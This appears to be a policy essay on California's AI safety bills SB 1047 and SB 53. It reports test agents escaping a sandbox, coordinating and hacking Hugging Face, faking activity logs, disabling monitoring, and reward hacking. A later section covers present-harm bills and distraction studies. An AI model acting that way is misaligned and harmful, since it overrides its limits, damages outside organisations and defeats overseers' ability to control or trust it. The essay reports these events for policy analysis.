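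Researchers can test part of the disagreement about cyberattacks without waiting for a disaster. AISI plans to test models against simulated networks that are actively monitored and respond to intruders in real time. If the best models fail there, the sceptics' confidence in defenders will look much better founded. For biology, the comparable test would be a larger version of Hong and colleagues' trial, with current models and more experienced participants.

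## Whether loss of control was hypothetical

When the Legislature voted on SB 1047, the bill's clause on autonomous conduct had less evidence behind it than any other clause. Nobody could name an AI system that had broken into another company's computers without a person telling it to.

The evidence of AI systems doing things nobody had asked for came from games and tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a program from about ten years earlier that, while learning to play a boat-racing game, kept hitting the same targets for points and never finished the race. Researchers call this reward hacking. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that outside testers had found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Anthropic's policy manager Kyla Guru later told legislators that the company's models of mid-2024 had scored close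 to zero on its cybersecurity tests, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

The closest precedent came after the Legislature had passed SB 1047 but before Newsom decided whether to sign it. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI published safety test results for its o1 model. In one hacking exercise, the target failed to start, so the model exploited a mistake in the test setup to get the answer another way. OpenAI called this benign, but also considered it an early form of what theorists had predicted, that a system pursuing almost any goal would try to gain access and resources.

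In August 2024, then, "speculative" was a fair description of this clause.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking computers. The agents ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and were supposed to work separately and have no internet access.

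The agents escaped their sandbox, left messages for one another on a message board and looked for answers elsewhere. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. Agents running an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the intrusion. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions.

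The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also copied some private test data to a public page. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used accounts on four other services. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data, and none of these reports mentions an injury.

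There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most agents already had the right answer. Their written reasoning shows that they broke in because they had read online that the scoring system would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in gained them nothing.

In its reasoning, one agent noted that it should not harm real systems and that Hugging Face was not its target. It paused, but after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it carried on as if someone in charge had given permission. Other agents called the attack unethical and refused to take part.

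OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. An agent left the first message on 12 May, during training. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant. They made repairs, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. After the break-in, agents spent six more days attacking OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face told the public about the intrusion.

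OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. They confirmed much of the story, but the scope of their review was narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says they were to look only at 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local says 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes May. The two organisations also agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so although the public has independent evidence of what the agents did, it has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of how the company handled it.

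### Anthropic's breaches and other cases

The Hugging Face incident prompted Anthropic to review 141,000 of its test logs. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which its models had got into the systems of real organisations. Guru told legislators that somebody had connected the test environments to the internet by mistake, and that the models carried on as though they were still in the exercise. The models used very basic techniques. She said no customer data was affected, and the safeguards on Anthropic's public models would have blocked the attacks.

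These cases are different in kind from OpenAI's. Anthropic's models had been instructed to attack, and they hit the wrong targets because of a human error. OpenAI's agents had to defeat the barrier first, and at least some of them recorded that they were going beyond their task.

There were smaller incidents too. The day before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed that another unreleased model had left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In April, a researcher had challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. It did, and then reached the wider internet, which it had not been asked to do. Meta has also reported agents acting without authorisation, according to Mission Local. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May.

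### The incidents under the two laws

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three breaches |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047: critical harm | No | No |
| SB 1047: safety incident, to be reported within 72 hours | Probably | Arguable |
| SB 53: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage | No | No |
| SB 53: loss of control that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no known injury | No known injury |
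| SB 53: deception of the developer | Arguable | No sign of it in Guru's account |

The Hugging Face attack met most of the conditions for a critical harm under SB 1047. The agents had very little human supervision, and breaking into a company's computers is a crime if a person does it on purpose. But the bill also required mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and the theft of some test data and passwords is very unlikely to come near that.

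OpenAI would still have had to report the incident if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Hundreds of agents taking over another company's servers would very likely have met that test. The 72-hour deadline would have made little difference in July because OpenAI told the public about its role a day after discovering it. A report in May would have been more useful. If the agents' first access to the internet had counted as a safety incident, the Attorney General could have learned of it about six weeks before the break-in. But OpenAI's lawyers would probably have argued that a few agents fetching web pages did not raise the risk of a critical harm.

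The bill's other duties would have helped to different degrees. The ban on releasing a dangerous model would not have covered a model that OpenAI was only testing. OpenAI had a kind of off switch, since it began stopping the tests on 19 July, but it hadn't known that it needed to use it. The duty to write and follow a safety protocol was more relevant, because a good protocol would have specified who must act when an agent escapes. The state could have sought a civil penalty if it proved that OpenAI broke that duty and that doing so led to the theft.

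Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody was hurt, which rules out three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident and leaves only the fourth, a model deceiving its developer.

KQED says that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exception covers only tests designed to elicit the deception itself, and ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking. METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. If they did this to hide from OpenAI, the exception should not apply, though the state would still have to show that the deception made a disaster materially more likely. Snow gave his opinion sixteen days before METR published its finding about the logs.

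A later discovery may fit the fourth category better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If they did so in ordinary work, no exception for tests would apply.

### What the state has been told, and what it has done

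The public cannot check whether any company has reported an incident under SB 53, because the law exempts the reports from public records requests. According to CalMatters, companies may redact trade secrets even from the versions legislators see. The Office of Emergency Services must give the Legislature and the governor an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

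Enforcement has come through older laws. In August, Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena to OpenAI, after his state joined others in a letter demanding answers (Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent his own subpoena in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. His suit alleges public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

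The lawsuit gives some support to opponents who said in 2024 that existing law was enough, since Bonta could sue without SB 1047. But he sued four months after the attack, on legal theories a judge may reject, and his office complains that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. SB 1047 would have let him get the full safety protocol on request and sue under a duty of care written for this situation.

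Bonta said the attack had "evoked science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok", but he called it the predictable result of a company culture that put growth ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). On his account, loss of control is an industrial accident, which the law can already deal with.

### Observed fact or contained failure?

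One reading of these events is that AI systems acting outside their instructions are no longer hypothetical. OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" and says that capable agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". OpenAI has reasons to sound responsible, but this is an admission against its own interest, and Hugging Face, the target, also recorded the attack.

The second reading is that these were mostly failures in testing, with limited damage. OpenAI had told the agents to hack and had removed the safeguards. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Hugging Face's staff stopped the intrusion on their own. OpenAI later found that the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT could make its models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure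 in the same test. It also found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

Much of this is convincing, but "contained" is the wrong word for what happened in July, because the agents got out of the sandbox and the victim stopped them. Testing was also not the only setting. The first messages between agents appeared during training, and OpenAI found that such exchanges became more common during one training run. The monitoring result is less reassuring now that some agents have proved able to disable monitoring.

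A hundredfold improvement can also leave many failures. If, to use invented figures, one test run in ten led to an attack on outside systems, the extra controls would cut that to one in 1,000, and a company that did 100,000 such runs would still have about 100 attacks. Safeguards also protect people only where someone uses them, and OpenAI expects other models, including open ones that anybody can run without its controls, to reach similar abilities soon.

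The second reading is much stronger on mass casualties and extinction. The agents had a narrow aim, finding test answers, and apparently were not trying to hurt anyone. They got in one another's way, ignored requests to pause and spent days on an attack that could not improve their scores. Some did start collecting passwords and access for the group instead of working on their own tasks, as the theorists had predicted, but the group was still a long way from being able to defeat humanity.

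A serious accident requires much less. The agents broke into Hugging Face because they expected to find answers there. If they had expected to find them on a hospital's server, the same persistence could have endangered patients. The public record doesn't show how likely that is, or whether agents would hold back from a more dangerous target as some did from Hugging Face. The incidents show that agents can carry out an unauthorised attack on an outside company, which is one step towards a critical harm, but it is still a forecast that such an attack would lead to hundreds of deaths or $500 million of damage.

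### What the two sides say now

Wiener told Mission Local that people had called the risks science fiction, and that "we were right, and the critics were wrong". He also believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack. Both claims hold if he means that agents would soon act outside their instructions and that the bill had a reporting rule for it, but the harms the bill defined as critical have not happened.

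His side's success is also a little awkward, because this summer's events best illustrate the clause the sponsors talked about least in 2024.

Nathan Calvin, now at Encode AI, argues that SB 1047 would have required audits and made companies do more to prevent such incidents. The audits might have come too late to help, because the requirement would not have started until 2026 and a company's first audit could have fallen after July. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state policy by about two years.

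In July, before the details came out, Wiener told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong. By September he was looking beyond legislation. He joined Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who wrote their own states' AI safety laws, in calling on the leading companies to agree to develop AI more slowly and have outsiders check that they did (Senator Scott Wiener's office's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*). Wiener is running for Congress, and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have given hundreds of thousands of dollars in support.

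Of SB 1047's opponents, OpenAI has changed its position the most. It opposed SB 1047 and, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026), also opposed SB 53, but it now wants California to make SB 53 stricter.

Lofgren and Khanna told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing SB 1047. Most of the other members who signed the August 2024 letter declined to comment or did not reply. Khanna still prefers federal rules and wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. He says this method caused the incident. OpenAI's findings partly support him, since training had rewarded some models for probing the systems around them, but the company says only that this may have contributed. Khanna's 2024 statement on the bill did not mention loss of control, but his proposal treats it as a serious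 danger.

When Mission Local asked about the veto, Newsom's office pointed to SB 53, which it said was designed to be updated as threats changed. On 18 November, two days after Bonta sued, the state published recommendations for new AI safety legislation. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that the recommendations include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies.

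## Whether the bill drew attention from present harms

SB 1047 could have addressed real harms and still been a mistake if it displaced laws against harms that AI was already causing. Lofgren and the other members of Congress had complained that the bill largely ignored these harms. This complaint can mean that the bill didn't cover them, that it used up time and political effort the Legislature could have spent on them, or that talk of catastrophe makes the public care less about them.

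The bill didn't cover present harms such as a faked recording of a candidate or a hiring program that marks women down, because neither would have been a "critical harm." Whether that is a fault depends on what else the Legislature was doing. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) pointed out to Lofgren that Congress often bundles proposals on one subject into a single bill, while the California Legislature usually considers them one by one. He wrote that the session had begun with more than 50 AI bills and that about 30 were still alive. He listed nine, mostly on discrimination, deepfakes and misinformation. None was about environmental damage or job losses in general, which Lofgren had also mentioned.

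### What became of the nine bills

| Bill | Main purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1836 | Let people sue over unauthorised digital replicas of the dead | Signed |
| AB 2355 | Make political advertisers disclose their use of AI | Signed |
| SB 942 | Make AI companies mark their systems' output and offer detection tools | Signed |
| AB 2655 | Make large platforms remove or label election deepfakes | Signed, but a judge struck it down in 2025 |
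| AB 2839 | Ban deceptive AI content in election material | Signed, but a judge struck it down in 2025 |
| AB 1856 | Extend the "revenge porn" offence to deepfakes | Failed, but Newsom signed a similar bill |
| SB 933 | Extend child pornography law to AI images | Failed, but Newsom signed a similar bill |
| AB 3211 | Require watermarks and labels on AI content | Failed, though SB 942 covers some of the same ground |
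| AB 2930 | Make companies check automated decision tools for bias | Failed |

AB 1856 and SB 933 both stopped in committee on 15 August, according to CalMatters' *AB 1856* and *SB 933* (both 2024). Their failure made little difference, because Newsom signed SB 926 on sexual deepfakes and AB 1831 on AI-generated child pornography. The watermarking bill, AB 3211, passed the Assembly 62–0, but the Senate never took it up. Of the nine bills, only AB 2930, on discrimination, had no counterpart among the laws Newsom signed.

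Newsom said he had signed 17 AI bills in the 30 days before the veto, although his office's list contains 18. Four deal with sexual images and four with election deepfakes or the labelling of AI content. Two protect performers, living or dead, from unauthorised digital copies, and these are the closest the list comes to addressing job loss. None is a general law against discrimination by AI, and none concerns environmental damage. The members of Congress therefore had some grounds for saying the state's laws had gaps, but much weaker grounds on deepfakes than on discrimination.

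The two laws that a judge struck down show that good evidence of a harm doesn't guarantee a sound law against it. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230 (*Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655*, 2025). Later that month the same judge, John Mendez, found that AB 2839 violated free speech protections (Bloomberg Law, *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’*, 2025). He accepted that deepfakes "arguably pose significant risks to electoral integrity" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025), but he did not think the state could deal with them through censorship.

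### Whether SB 1047 crowded out the discrimination bill

If SB 1047 displaced anything, it was most likely AB 2930. Its author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, wanted companies to assess AI tools for bias before using them for important decisions about jobs, housing, credit or health care. The bill went to the inactive file about 15 minutes before the Legislature adjourned on 31 August, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024), which suggests that it ran out of time.

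According to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*, Bauer-Kahan withdrew her bill because the Senate appropriations committee had narrowed it to employment, where state agencies were already drafting rules. Lack of time was therefore probably not the main problem, and SB 1047 had cleared its last vote two days before the withdrawal.

Bauer-Kahan's other attempts are better evidence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) mentions a substantially similar bill of hers from 2023, which died in an Assembly committee before Wiener had introduced SB 1047. In 2024, while SB 1047 was in progress, the Assembly passed her new version 50–14. She tried again with AB 1018 in 2025 but held it back on the eve of adjournment, partly because of the technology industry's concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination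 Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025). The proposal failed in all three years, but it got further in 2024 than in 2023. These failures don't prove that SB 1047 did no damage, but they suggest that something else was stopping the proposal.

The most likely obstacle to AB 2930 was the number of companies it would have affected. SB 1047 covered a handful of developers, whereas a law on biased decisions applies to banks, hospitals, insurers and ordinary employers. KQED counted nearly 100 companies opposed to AB 2930, including the drug maker Pfizer and the dating app company Bumble, and whole industries asked for exemptions.

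Some of SB 1047's opponents also fought the bills on present harms. Google, Meta and OpenAI lobbied against AB 2930. The California Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice opposed AB 3211, the watermarking bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 3211 (Wicks)*. NetChoice had dismissed SB 1047's harms as theoretical, but people had already used deepfakes to humiliate schoolgirls and to imitate President Biden's voice in calls to voters.

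This weakens the suggestion that the industry would have welcomed laws against demonstrable harms if there had been no SB 1047, but it doesn't prove bad faith. A company can think one bill targets the wrong harm and still object to how another bill addresses a real one. Google objected, for example, that AB 2930 defined discrimination too broadly, and Bauer-Kahan changed some of the wording. OpenAI later came to support AB 3211. Some civil liberties groups also opposed these bills, including ACLU California Action and the Electronic Frontier Foundation on AB 2930 and Oakland Privacy on AB 3211.

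### Experiments on public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. The experiments ran between February and June 2024, while SB 1047 was moving through the Legislature. They included 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

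Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the headlines consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real ones in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

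The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the many comparisons they made.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | — | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | — | +0.12 |
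| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–10) | — | — | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | — | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | — | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen, but only one did. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. That difference narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the third study rules out, with 95 percent confidence, a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of its ten-point scales.

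That is good evidence against a large, immediate effect. But participants read only five headlines and answered straight away, whereas voters take in years of news. In the main ratings, participants also didn't have to choose between harms, since they could give every one a nine. A harder test would require people to divide a fixed budget between preventing bias and preventing bioweapons.

A later study points the same way, though it didn't test distraction directly. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested several messages on 1,063 respondents to find ones that would mobilise people to demand AI regulation. Existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, while jobs and children showed the most potential. The study also found that public searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides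 linked to AI. Since extinction warnings move so few people, they are unlikely to distract people from their other worries.

### Voters' concern and legislators' attention

Voters can worry about deepfakes and bioweapons at the same time, but legislative committees have limited hearings and staff, and a governor can set up only so many expert groups. Lawmakers could therefore spend less time on discrimination even if the public cared about it as much as ever.

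Public opinion may also matter less on AI than on other subjects. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and found that AI ranked low among the problems they thought important. They cite research showing that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions mostly decide policy. Hoes and Gilardi studied ordinary people, who on this account have the least influence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, likewise treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

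### The case against existential-risk advocacy

Researchers who study the present harms of AI make the strongest remaining version of the objection, because theirs is about institutions. Alex Hanna heads research at Distributed AI Research, a nonprofit that former Google AI ethics researchers created. She told KQED that with SB 1047, legislators were paying too much attention to existential risk and too little to specific kinds of discrimination. She would rather they considered banning facial recognition in criminal investigations, where it has already led to racial discrimination. In Scientific American, she and Emily Bender, whose testimony Lofgren had cited, accused AI companies of publishing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

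The companies' behaviour in 2024 is hard to reconcile with that accusation. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed both SB 1047 and the discrimination bill, but they should have welcomed SB 1047 if they wanted legislators to concentrate on catastrophe instead of bias. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, also questions the idea that warnings of extinction created the excitement about AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the excitement and the fear. It may well have prompted many of California's 50 AI bills too.

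Some critics of existential-risk advocacy also worried about harms that SB 1047 covered. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority? (2023)* argued that a "rogue human" using AI would be far more likely to do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much sooner. This was a good reason to object to the 2023 statement on extinction, but not to SB 1047, which was largely about misuse.

Hanna's point does not depend on the companies' motives, however. After the veto, California convened an expert group on catastrophic risk and, in September 2025, enacted a law on it. That same month, Bauer-Kahan's bill on discrimination failed again. Legislators may have found it easier to regulate a few AI developers than thousands of employers and insurers. But even if nobody set out to distract them, legislators who keep choosing the easier bill can neglect people who have already lost a job or a home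 to a biased program.

Some groups that campaigned on those present harms did not see SB 1047 as a rival. Economic Security California Action, one of its three sponsors, also supported AB 2930. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, who had helped organise a working group on AI with labour, privacy and human rights groups, lobbied for AB 2930. When AB 2930 failed, she said California's rules still had "gaping holes", but she called the passage of SB 1047 important progress.

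An article in TIME gives a reason for wanting both kinds of law: independent audits have already uncovered bias in facial recognition and could later catch AI systems that subvert human control. That is true of audits in general, but SB 1047's auditors would have checked only whether developers complied with the bill, so they would have had no reason to look for bias. By establishing that the state can inspect AI companies, the bill would have done more for later AI laws than for victims of discrimination.

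Gerard de Graaf, who ran the European Union's office in San Francisco, also treated the bills as parts of one programme. He visited the legislators who introduced SB 1047, AB 2930 and AB 3211, none of which became law, and told CalMatters that the three together would achieve most of what the EU's AI Act sets out to do.
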